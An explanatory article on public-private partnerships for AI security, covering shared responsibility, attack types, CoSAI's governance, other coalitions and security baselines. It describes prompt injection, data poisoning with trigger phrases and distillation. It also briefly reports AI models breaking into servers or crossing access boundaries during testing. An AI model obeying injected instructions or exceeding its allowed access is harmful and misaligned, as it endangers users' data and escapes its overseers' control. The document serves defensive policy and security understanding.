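# Public-private partnerships for securing AI systems: coalitions, information sharing and cloud security rules

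## What has to be protected, and who controls it

In public-private partnerships for securing AI systems, governments and companies work together to protect AI from cyberattack and to protect other systems from attackers who use AI. Some are industry coalitions that publish free guidance. Others are channels for sharing news of attacks, or rules about which clouds may hold government data. Governments usually work through partnerships because private companies own most of what needs protecting: the AI models, the data centers that run them, and much of the critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water, banking and hospitals, whose failure would seriously harm a country).

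A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. To put the model to use, someone has to load the weights onto chips in a data center, usually through a cloud company's software, and connect them to an application. Different companies tend to own these pieces, so it takes some work to determine who must protect what.

### Four layers

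| Layer | What is in it | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Data center and chips | Buildings, power supply, servers and the processors that train and run models | A cloud company or a specialist operator; some AI developers build their own |
| Cloud platform | The software that rents out computing: accounts, storage, networks, access keys | A cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, though each customer sets its own users and permissions |
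| Model and its data | The weights, the training data and the records of testing | The model's developer, or, where the weights are free to download, whoever runs the copy |
| Application and agents | Chatbots, coding tools, and agents that take actions through other software | The company that builds the application, together with the organization that puts it to use |

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) divides AI systems differently from the table, into five layers. It comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project launched in July 2024 that publishes security guidance and tools. The framework combines chips and the cloud in one platform layer and has separate layers for the customer's business rules and information. Keeping hardware separate, as the table does, is useful because some threats depend on who can enter the building or which country it is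 in.

The table's last column includes the word "usually" because the same company can be both a supplier and a customer. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that OpenAI supplies models to others and is also a customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Salesforce sells an AI application and buys the underlying cloud and AI services from firms such as Amazon and Microsoft. A hospital that buys such an application may depend on three or four companies but have a contract with only one.

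### Shared responsibility

Cloud companies have a standard answer to this, which they call shared responsibility: the division of security duties between a cloud provider and its customer. Roughly, each side secures what it controls. Where the line falls depends on what the customer has bought, as Microsoft tells customers who are planning to use AI. There are three common types of purchase:

- Software as a service is a finished application, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. The provider runs nearly everything. The customer decides who may use the application and what data goes into it.
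- Platform as a service is a set of building blocks, such as Amazon's Bedrock, which offers ready-made models. The customer builds the application and has to secure it.
- Infrastructure as a service is rented machinery. The customer brings its own model and software and answers for both, while the provider looks after the machines and keeps one customer's computing separate from another's.

AI adds parties that the older two-sided scheme left out, above all the model's developer. CoSAI therefore starts from the principle that every component should have exactly one accountable party. Without this, it expects each supplier to blame another. It works through an example of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads so that the system acts for the attacker. Here, the attacker gets a customer-service chatbot to reveal personal data from a connected database.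 The model's developer is responsible for how susceptible the model is to such instructions, and for documenting the weakness. The cloud provider is responsible for the isolation that limits how far the damage spreads. The application's developer should have checked the inputs and kept the chatbot away from personal data. The organization that deployed the chatbot had to classify that data, decide what the chatbot could see, and have a plan for incidents.

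The scheme gets harder to apply as AI systems act more on their own. CoSAI grades agents from L0, which only provide information, to L5, which make decisions across several domains that people review afterwards. At the two lowest grades, the user or the user's organization is accountable because a person starts every action. In the middle grades, the application's developer is accountable. At the top two, CoSAI says the developer and the company that supplies the agent platform share accountability, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of one accountable party. For L5 agents, CoSAI advises customers to get the supplier's accountability written into a contract.

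A published division of duties is not binding until a contract or law adopts it, and a court may divide the duties differently. CoSAI describes a case in which a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to pay a passenger $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the airline's policy on bereavement fares. The passenger did not have to work out which supplier's software was at fault. CoSAI also makes the customer organization solely accountable for some duties, such as detecting "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval.

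### The main attacks

Security researchers often sort attacks by the stage of a model's life when they occur and by the attacker's goals and knowledge, as Hamin (2026) does in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For partnerships, sorting attacks by layer is more practical because each layer has an owner whom partners can contact.

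Theft of model weights is an attack on the model layer, but the thief normally reaches the weights through the cloud platform or with an insider's help. For example, an intruder with administrator access could copy the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) and run it elsewhere without the developer's safeguards. Distillation has a similar aim, but the attacker asks a model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers, without the weights ever leaving the developer's servers. US agencies have accused six China-based AI firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Developers have to detect the suspicious accounts, because better protection of the stored weights does not prevent distillation.

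Poisoned training data also affects the model layer, but the attack happens earlier. An attacker might alter web pages that a developer will later collect, so that the finished model misbehaves whenever its input contains a chosen phrase. HSToday's *NSA's AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies recommend tracking where data came from and using digital signatures to confirm that each revision is genuine. The guidance also covers data drift, which can occur without an attacker.

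Compromised software components can affect any layer. In a typical case, an attacker hides malicious code in a free software package, a programmer installs the package, and the code runs with the programmer's permissions. Prompt injection targets the application layer. For example, an assistant that reads a user's email opens a message containing hidden instructions to forward the user's files to a stranger. But as CoSAI's chatbot case shows, part of the weakness lies in the underlying model, and the application's developer cannot fix that part.

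Attackers can use stolen credentials to get into the cloud platform. For example, an attacker finds an access key that a programmer left in public code, logs in as the customer, and reads the training data or runs up the customer's bill. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, describes a variation in which attackers used their own AI agent to seize models that the owners had left exposed. The agent then used the captured models to mine cryptocurrency and steal more credentials.

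### Protecting AI, and protecting everything else from AI

Most cases are less mixed, and it helps to distinguish protecting AI systems from protecting ordinary systems against attackers who use AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft NIST guide for organizations, covers these under the headings "Secure" and "Thwart", and adds a third, "Defend", for using AI in one's own cyber defense. NIST draws the three as overlapping circles, but an organization can need one without the others. For example, a small water company that has never bought an AI product still has to protect itself against attackers who use AI.

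Two incidents in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, concern only the second job, defending against attackers who use AI. In February 2026 an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack, breaking into devices with stolen passwords. The devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity beyond the password. The remedy was standard security practice that long predates generative AI. In June 2026 investigators described attackers who had set several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and report which techniques escaped detection. Neither incident put model weights at risk.

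Partnerships often put protecting AI models and strengthening other systems' defenses under one title. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is an example. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Its provisions include hardening government networks, a clearinghouse for software flaws, and government access to powerful models before release. A company's promise to cooperate on "AI security" may therefore cover its own models, its customers' defenses, or both, and only the detailed terms specify which.

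### Why neither side can do it alone

Companies own the systems and hold the logs where an attack first shows up. They can close an account or release a fix within hours. But each company sees only its own customers, and companies have no power to make arrests.

Governments have powers and information that companies lack. Intelligence agencies learn about foreign attackers by means closed to private firms. Governments can also prosecute attackers. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. As very large customers, governments can refuse to buy insecure products. The distillation warning illustrates the two sides' roles fairly well. The questions arrived at the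 companies' own servers, but an accusation against six foreign firms carries more weight from three government agencies than from a competitor.

The two sides own complementary pieces but may be slow to combine them. GAO judges that the US government still moves too slowly for the threat, and several of the experts it convened named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key problems. This is expert opinion, not a measurement of what better sharing would prevent, but the experts came from government, industry and universities.

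### Voluntary, contractual and statutory commitments

The most useful thing to know about any promise in this field is what happens to a party that breaks it.

Under the White House's June 2026 order, AI developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A covered frontier model is one that the government judges to have passed a classified threshold of cyber capability. A developer that declines breaks no rule and faces no legal penalty, and the White House specified that nothing in that section of the order authorizes mandatory licensing of new models.

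A contractual commitment binds whoever signs it, and the other party can enforce it. For instance, a cloud provider has to accept the security terms of FedRAMP, the program that assesses and authorizes cloud services for US federal agencies, only if it wants to sell to those agencies.

A statutory commitment applies whether or not a company agrees to it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, imposes obligations on an AI system according to how risky its use is, and regulators can fine a company that ignores them.

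Voluntary guidance becomes contractual when a buyer copies it into a purchase agreement. Official-sounding instruments, meanwhile, may bind fewer people than their names suggest. An executive order directs federal agencies, and the "Binding Operational Directives" that the June order calls for bind civilian agencies, not private companies. Under its terms, the order also creates no right that an outside party could enforce against the government, so a developer that hands over an unreleased model has reason to want the order's confidentiality assurances in a signed agreement.

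### The agencies

Five public bodies recur in these partnerships:

- CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defends civilian federal networks and offers advice and services to operators of critical infrastructure.
- The NSA gathers foreign communications intelligence and protects military and classified systems; its director also decides which models count as covered frontier models.
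- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST in the Commerce Department, tests AI models and develops methods for evaluating them.
- The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organizations on cyber defense and helps them through serious incidents.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and studies the safeguards on them.

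Official documents now call the American center CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change follows an order of September 29, 2026 that made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The center's standing is less settled than that of the other four. Its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. Later the same month, however, the center released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

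### A short history

The basic arrangement is older than modern AI. In 1998 President Clinton asked the operators of critical infrastructure to set up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), where members of a sector exchange threat data, and the banks opened theirs the following year. In 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act to protect companies that share such data. Congress created the agency CISA in 2018, and in 2021 CISA opened the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) to work with companies on threats and incidents. Arrangements specific to AI began to appear in 2023, when Google published a security framework for AI and the British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute. Google and other companies launched CoSAI in July 2024. Adkins and Venables (2024) announced in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding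 member organizations* that the security of AI's software supply chain would be among its first three projects. The NSA and its partners issued their guidance on training data in 2025, and NIST released its draft profile that December. The White House's order of June 2026 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 30 days to form the clearinghouse for software flaws with industry, and 60 days to design the voluntary framework for access to models.

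## What the Coalition for Secure AI and similar groups ask of their members

Anyone can use CoSAI's free papers without joining. Most of the requirements for members in its governing documents concern money, votes, copyright and patents, and almost none concern how members secure their own systems. A supplier that advertises its membership has therefore made few commitments to CoSAI about its own security.

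CoSAI is a project of OASIS Open, a nonprofit consortium that develops technical standards and open-source software. CoSAI (2024) wrote a short charter for its launch, and it must also follow OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022). Separate rules from CoSAI (2024) cover its technical committee and working groups. The governing board last updated them in October 2025.

### Which parts of the charter count

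Under the OASIS rules, the statement of purpose in a project's charter is "only informative", while the scope of work limits which specifications the project can approve. CoSAI's promise to "champion" standardized frameworks appears in its charter under the heading "Business Benefits" and creates no duty for anyone.

The charter of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) limits its scope to building, integrating, deploying and operating AI systems securely. Its examples of relevant risks include model theft, poisoned training data, prompt injection and attacks that extract private information from a trained model. The scope excludes misinformation, hallucinations, bias and hateful content, as well as the use of AI to generate malware or phishing messages, which CoSAI treats as a matter of content safety. The boundary is not entirely clear, because CoSAI's planned work also includes recommendations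 on preventing abuse of public language models. The board may clarify or narrow the scope but may not widen it, so sponsors who wanted to take on content safety would presumably have to start another project.

### Who may join, and what it costs

Anyone can take part in the technical work without paying. They can comment or report a bug straight away, but they must sign a contributor license agreement before submitting text or code, as must any organization they represent.

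Organizations that want a vote on the governing board become sponsors and pay annual dues. CoSAI's *Join Us* page lists dues for general sponsors by headcount: $2,600 for a firm with fewer than 10 employees, $6,300 for up to 99, $12,500 for up to 499, $19,000 for up to 1,999 and $31,500 for larger firms. Universities, nonprofit trade associations, local government agencies and national agencies from developing economies pay $1,300. Premier sponsors pay $70,000 and get more prominent publicity. According to OASIS Open's *Join an Open Project*, they may also direct up to $20,000 of their dues to an extra service or activity they choose, if the board agrees.

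The dues pay for administration, legal management of contributions, events and outreach. CoSAI had nine premier sponsors on its board in November 2026, and their dues would total $630,000 a year at list price. That is plenty for running meetings and publishing papers, but it would not pay for many security audits of companies the size of Google.

### Who decides

Each sponsor may appoint one voting member to the governing board, so a startup with nine employees has the same vote as a premier sponsor while paying about a twenty-seventh as much. The board approves official publications, decides which workstreams to set up and oversees the budget. It normally works by consensus and holds formal votes only on certain matters, such as choosing its chairs or approving a specification.

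Seats on the technical steering committee, which oversees the workstreams, depend partly on how much a sponsor pays and when it joined. Premier sponsors and founding sponsors may each appoint a member, but a general sponsor that joined later has no right to a seat. The board also appoints people from outside the sponsoring organizations, at least two in total and at most one per workstream. In March 2025 it invited OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, to take one of these seats. In *CosAI welcomes OWASP!*, van der Veer (2025) told OWASP's board that OWASP was the first non-sponsor on the committee.

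Two other rules limit any one company's influence. No organization may hold more than one vote on the steering committee. The committee also has a vote on the governing board, and the person who casts it must come from a non-sponsor seat, so that no sponsor votes twice.

A paper starts in a workstream, whose leaders must get the contributors' agreement. The steering committee and the board then review it for five days, the committee votes, and the board has another three to five days to reach consensus. OASIS separately requires the board to give contributors 14 days' notice before deciding on an official release. A finished draft could still complete this process in under a month.

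### Licenses and patents

CoSAI releases its documents and data under the Creative Commons Attribution license, which lets anyone copy and adapt them, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. It releases its code and models under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 license. Members keep control of work they have not contributed. The charter gives the example of Google's Secure AI Framework, which remains separate unless Google contributes parts of it.

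Contributors also promise not to use their patents to sue people for implementing a contribution that CoSAI includes in an approved specification. A company with a seat on the governing board makes this promise for the whole specification, including the parts that other members wrote. A company that withdraws is still bound by its promise for drafts that the board approved more than seven days before the withdrawal. A company may suspend its promise toward anyone who claims that its contribution infringes a patent.

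This is probably the most demanding thing CoSAI asks of its members, and it may well take more time from a company's patent lawyers than from its security staff.

### What the workstreams do

CoSAI began with three workstreams and CoSAI now lists four:

- Software supply chain security looks for ways to show where a model came from. It extends SLSA, an existing framework for recording how software was built, so that a buyer could check who trained a model and whether anyone has altered it since.
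- Preparing defenders works out what organizations should invest in as attackers and businesses make more use of AI.
- AI security risk governance develops a list of risks and controls, with a checklist and scorecard for judging whether an AI product is ready. (A control is a single security requirement that can be checked, such as encrypting stored data.)
- Secure design patterns for agentic systems, the newest, covers AI agents.

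A workstream's leader need not work for a sponsor.

### What a member must do

None of these documents obliges a member to follow CoSAI's guidance. A cloud company could help write the shared responsibility framework, vote for it, and still divide duties differently in its own customer contracts. The rules come closest to testing adoption late in the process, when the board wants to put a specification forward as an OASIS standard. The board then needs three statements from organizations that have used the specification, but other members don't have to use it.

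Members do not have to report incidents either, and CoSAI would be a poor place to do so. OASIS requires its projects to keep contributions, documents and technical discussions on publicly visible tools, and forbids deleting contributions. If a company posted the details of an unfixed weakness there, attackers could read them too.

No clause gives CoSAI or OASIS the right to inspect a member's systems. The "auditable" records that the OASIS rules call for are records of who has signed the contributor agreement. The charter initially set deadlines for a survey paper from the founding workstreams by the end of 2024 and a media event by the first quarter of 2025. Both deadlines applied to the project as a whole, with no penalty for missing them.

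| What a member does or fails to do | What follows under these documents |
|---|---|
| Stops paying dues | It no longer qualifies for a sponsor's seat on the board |
| Does not sign the contributor agreement | CoSAI has to decline its contributions, and it cannot sit on the board |
| Misses two steering committee meetings in a row without notice or a substitute | Its representative loses the vote until they, or their substitute, have attended two in a row |
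| Breaks the code of conduct | The steering committee can remove the person responsible, if OASIS staff confirm the violation |
| Sues over a patent that its promise covers | The company it sues can point to the promise in its defense |
| Ignores the guidance, conceals an incident or leaves a flaw unfixed | Nothing |

Each sponsor also signs a membership agreement with OASIS, and a company's lawyers should read that too before it joins. As the table shows, a customer can infer little about a supplier's security from its sponsorship. A premier sponsor has paid its dues and made a promise about patents, but the customer has to find out in some other way whether its security is good.

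### Whether CoSAI is a public-private partnership

As of November 2026, no government agency has a seat on CoSAI's governing board. The coalition's *Leadership Team* page lists 44 organizations. Most are companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Huawei, as well as many small security firms. The list also includes four universities and Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute. Some of these academic members receive public money, but they do not represent a government. A sponsor may leave its board seat empty, so the page may not list every sponsor.

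Neither the rules nor the price explains the absence of governments. OASIS offers sponsorship to government agencies, and even a large agency from a rich country would pay at most $31,500 as a general sponsor. CoSAI says its steering committee has appointed seats for "academic, non-profit and government entities", but under the committee's own rules these are non-sponsor seats, and none are reserved for governments.

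CoSAI is better described as an industry coalition than as a public-private partnership. Governments can use its papers, and officials can comment on drafts like anyone else. Its most direct formal link with a public body is through MOSAIC, a group in which both CoSAI and NIST take part.

### Three other groups

The Frontier Model Forum is much smaller than CoSAI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 for companies that develop frontier models, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. All six companies also sit on CoSAI's board. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement on sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities in frontier AI.

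A signed agreement goes further, at least in form, than anything CoSAI requires on security. Some information-sharing agreements oblige each party to report certain events within a set time. Others mainly give legal protection to companies that choose to share, since competitors that exchange sensitive information can run into problems under competition law. The Forum presented its agreement as a way to facilitate sharing, which sounds more like the second kind. The Forum's small membership probably makes frank discussion easier, but a hospital or water company that runs one of these models takes no part in it.

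The Open Secure AI Alliance is newer and far larger. NVIDIA launched it on July 27, 2026, a few days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, counted nearly 40 companies at launch, while SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) put the founders at roughly two dozen. More than 120 organizations had joined by August 4, including BlackRock, Intel and Visa.

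Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were missing from the Alliance both at its launch and a week later, and Muncaster could not establish why. OpenAI and Anthropic were still absent in September, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. Both belong to CoSAI alongside NVIDIA, so they evidently do not object to coalitions in general or to joining one with NVIDIA. They may have stayed out because the Alliance has a position on a disputed policy question. It argues that defenders need powerful models whose weights they can download and run themselves, while the US government has been considering restrictions on some of these models. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell access to models that they keep on their own servers.

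The Alliance mostly produces software, while CoSAI mostly produces guidance. NVIDIA contributed a framework that the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes as making agents easier to test and audit. Microsoft contributed PyRIT, a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems, and Amazon contributed Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what.

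The Alliance has also proposed a channel for reporting incidents, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. Organizations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. The exchange would notify anyone affected, look for recurring failures, and publish recommendations and reusable tests. According to Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the draft emphasizes learning over blame or enforcement and bars any single vendor from controlling the findings.

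Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, gave Muncaster a good argument for such a channel. The usual system for disclosing software flaws assumes there is a flaw to name and a patch to release. When an agent finds and uses access it should not have had, there may be neither. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent's failed attempts to cross a boundary never make the news. However, some of the best material is outside the membership. Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which belongs to the Alliance, had both just disclosed attacks by their own models during testing. To learn from their next near miss, the exchange would need to take reports from non-members or persuade the two companies to join.

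In September 2026 the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many large open-source projects. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the organizations involved describe the foundation as a neutral home. The move should make it harder for NVIDIA to steer the group alone, but it does not determine who can vote or how members choose the leadership, so prospective members should ask for those terms.

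MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) is a coalition of organizations that write guidance. It launched on May 18, 2026 to make advice on securing AI clearer and more consistent. The Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) lists CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance, two OWASP projects and NIST among the charter members. NIST's membership gives MOSAIC the best claim of the four groups to be a public-private partnership. But NIST is not a regulator, and its participation does not make MOSAIC's advice binding.

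| Group | Who takes part | What it produces | What a member takes on | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI (July 2024) | 44 organizations on its board, mostly companies | Guidance and some tools | Dues, open licenses and a promise about patents | None on the board; agencies may sponsor |
| Frontier Model Forum (July 2023) | A few developers of frontier models | Research, and information sharing among members | A signed agreement on sharing information | None as members |
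| Open Secure AI Alliance (July 2026) | More than 120 organizations by August 2026 | Open-source security software; SAFE is a proposal | An invitation to contribute tools, models or research | Open to government partners |
| MOSAIC (May 2026) | Bodies that publish security guidance | Coordinated guidance on securing AI | Coordination with the other members | NIST is a charter member |

### The dispute over groups without binding duties

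Supporters of voluntary groups can point to how quickly these groups act. The Alliance published a proposal for sharing incidents eight days after it launched, which lawmakers could hardly have done. Jeremiah Fowler, a researcher at Black Hills Information Security, argued to Muncaster that it is better to develop standards now than to add defenses after something has gone wrong. But a proposal is much easier to produce than a working exchange, and the Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presents SAFE as a request for comments.

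Asking little of members also makes it easier to bring rivals together. CoSAI's board includes direct competitors as well as Huawei, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions, and they are unlikely to all agree to inspections by a common body. But a long membership list means less when joining requires little, and even with low demands, the Alliance's membership has gaps.

Perhaps the best argument for these groups is that outsiders can use what they produce. A small company with no connection to OASIS can use CoSAI's checklists on the same terms as Microsoft, and will still be able to if Microsoft leaves. The company still needs someone to find the checklists and time to apply them, a problem that free publication does not solve but that secrecy or a subscription fee would make worse.

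Critics' main objection is that members get publicity without taking on obligations. CoSAI lists using its logo in marketing materials and attracting prospective customers among the benefits of membership. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that many AI security initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments legislate. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, wanted agreed rules on who is liable when an agent does something outside its assigned task, but none of these groups has the power to impose them.

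Defenders of CoSAI can answer that its work is at least visible. A skeptical customer can check the public archives to see whether a supplier has contributed anything, and can write the guidance into its contracts. These points reasonably defend the value of CoSAI's papers, but are a weaker defense of the value of displaying its logo.

The lack of duties matters more for groups that collect incident reports than for groups that write checklists. A good checklist is useful whether or not its authors follow it, but the failures that other companies most need to hear about are often the ones a company most wants to keep quiet. SAFE's promise of confidentiality removes one reason for silence, but under the draft a company could still decide to report nothing.

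Duplication is another complaint, and the groups' own documents support it. In 2024 CoSAI said it was needed because developers faced a "patchwork of guidelines and standards", and it named five other organizations whose work it hoped not to repeat. Two years later, MOSAIC formed to reduce fragmentation by coordinating organizations that included CoSAI. CoSAI and the Alliance both now work on securing agents. Some overlap does little harm, since a design pattern from CoSAI and software from the Alliance could complement each other. Shared members should also help. But a two-person security team still has to decide which advice to read, and fewer documents would help it more than another coordinating body.

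A final concern is that large firms will write the rules to suit themselves. CoSAI's voting rules are a partial safeguard. The premier sponsors are only nine of the 44 organizations on the governing board, so they could not carry a vote there alone. They have more weight on the steering committee, which must pass a paper before the board can approve it. On that committee, they and the founding sponsors choose their own representatives, and outsiders have only a few seats. Large companies can also afford to assign staff to the drafting, an advantage that no voting rule can remove. Readers of the guidance can check whether it puts awkward duties on the big suppliers or mostly on their customers.

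### Five questions to ask of any coalition

1. Does its scope cover the problem at hand? Look for the exclusions as well as the aims. A company that wants help with AI-written phishing, for example, will find the subject on CoSAI's list of exclusions.
2. What must a member do, and which signed document requires it? Look for "must" and "shall" in the rules, the membership agreement and any separate agreement on sharing information. Press releases and mission statements do not count.
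3. What happens to a member that does nothing? If it keeps its seat and its logo, membership is weak evidence of good security.
4. Who has a vote, and does any government body have one? Check the committee that approves the technical work as well as the main board, and treat "open to government" as an invitation until an agency accepts it.
5. What can an outsider see and use? At a minimum, look for published results, a license that permits reuse, a record of who contributed, and examples of organizations that have put the work into practice.

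## Choosing and applying a security baseline for an AI system

A security baseline is the minimum set of controls that an organization decides a system must have. Since early 2025, several public bodies and industry groups have published baselines for AI. None is law for private companies, and some are still drafts. Their level of detail also varies widely. The main European standard requires companies to limit what an AI system may do on other systems but does not specify a method, while CoSAI's guidance on agents specifies even the kind of login token to issue. Most companies will want one broad document, plus one or two detailed ones for the technology they use.

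### The UK code and the European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models, with numbered provisions under each. In the provisions, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The requirements apply only to organizations that choose to follow the code, because the government defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code". The code is for organizations that build AI systems, deploy them or control their data. A firm that only sells models, without developing or deploying them, is probably outside its scope.

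The government intended the code to become an international standard. ETSI, a European standards body, issued a first version in April 2025, which ETSI (2025) described as 13 core principles expanding to 72 trackable ones. The final version, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), followed in December and repeats much of the UK code word for word. Three of its requirements matter especially for agents:

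- Developers and operators must give an AI system only those permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and must assess the risks.
- Developers, operators and whoever controls the data must keep an inventory of their assets, including how these connect.
- Operators must log what the system and its users do, so that they can investigate incidents.

National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Adoption does not make the standard law. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no linked directive or regulation, so meeting the standard does not necessarily satisfy the EU's AI Act.

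The standard will mostly bind companies through contracts. ETSI recommends that buyers check whether their suppliers follow it, and has a companion specification for assessing conformance. Two companies could both claim to conform and still have quite different protection, because operators may weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk. Buyers should therefore also ask suppliers for details.

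### NIST's drafts

Organizations that already use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing cyber risk, may prefer the AI profile that Megas and colleagues drafted in December 2025. They proposed a priority from 1 to 3 for each of the framework's outcomes, with separate ratings under the headings Secure, Defend and Thwart. Under Secure, their top priorities include giving AI systems their own traceable identities and granting agents only the permissions their role requires. Incident plans, which get a 3, should cover cutting a model's access to data and tools and restoring an earlier version of the model.

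The profile is meant for almost any organization that already has a cybersecurity program. It is also far from final. Public comments closed in January 2026, and NIST held three more working sessions that spring. In November, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

NIST is also preparing control overlays, which adapt SP 800-53, its general catalog of security controls, to particular uses of AI. FedRAMP draws on the same catalog. In one example from a discussion draft (NIST, 2026), the catalog's least-privilege control would require an organization to identify and authorize the minimum access rights for users, services, models and data pipelines. The draft covers only predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts when a machine will need repair. It also assumes that the organization has already implemented NIST's "moderate" set of ordinary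 controls, which is a lot of work for a small company starting from nothing.

The volume on agents comes last in the planned series. NIST hoped to release the first formal drafts by the end of June 2026, but *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, its project page updated on October 20, lists nothing later than the January outline. NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources, so companies deploying agents now will have to use another baseline.

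### The joint guidance on AI data

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is final guidance, written with CISA, the FBI and the Australian, New Zealand and British cyber agencies, mainly for organizations that use AI in their daily operations. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) "encouraged" defense contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to apply it, so the guidance is advisory even for them.

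Besides the tracking and digital signatures already described, the agencies recommend recording every change to the data in a log that nobody can edit. They want buyers to consider requiring suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products contain no data known to be compromised. They also advise that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. For example, if a coding agent summarizes a customer's confidential complaint in a public code repository, the company has disclosed confidential information.

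### CoSAI's papers and tools

CoSAI's publications each deal with a narrower problem.

The Risk Map, which Google donated, is a framework for identifying, analyzing and reducing AI security risks. It is most useful at the start, when a security team is listing what could go wrong.

CoSAI's work on the supply chain includes a June 2025 brief for executives that sets out six controls, and a September 2025 paper on signing models. To sign a model, its developer computes a short code, called a hash, from the model file and signs the hash with a secret key. Before loading the model, the user recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If anyone has changed even one number in the weights, the check fails. A model with a valid signature can still be unsafe, because its developer may have signed it without knowing that the training data was poisoned.

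The AI Incident Response Framework, from October 2025, gives security teams playbooks for detection, containment and recovery, according to CoSAI's *Security Guidance & Thought Leadership*. An April 2026 paper on agent identity and access management takes up a problem that CoSAI's January paper on the Model Context Protocol left open. The January paper's main rule was that people should be able to trace every request from the user, through the agent, to the tool that acted on it.

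Project CodeGuard, which Cisco developed, is a set of security rules for AI coding assistants. For example, an assistant following the rules should not write passwords into code. The rules can improve the code an assistant writes, but they don't affect which systems it can reach.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Legal force | Written for |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code | Final, January 2025 | Voluntary | Organizations that build or deploy AI, or control its data |
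| European standard (EN 304 223) | Final, December 2025 | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | The same organizations |
| NIST's AI profile | Preliminary draft | Voluntary | Any organization with a cybersecurity program |
| NIST's control overlays | Outline of one volume | None yet | Organizations that use NIST's control catalog |
| Joint guidance on AI data | Final, May 2025 | Advice | Organizations that use AI in their operations |
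| CoSAI's Model Context Protocol paper | Board-approved in January 2026, but still headed "Draft" | Voluntary | Developers and security staff who connect agents to tools |
| CoSAI's papers on signing, incidents and identity | Published September 2025 to April 2026 | Voluntary | Mostly security teams |
| Risk Map and CodeGuard | Open-source projects | Voluntary | Security teams; programmers who use AI assistants |

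### Which to choose

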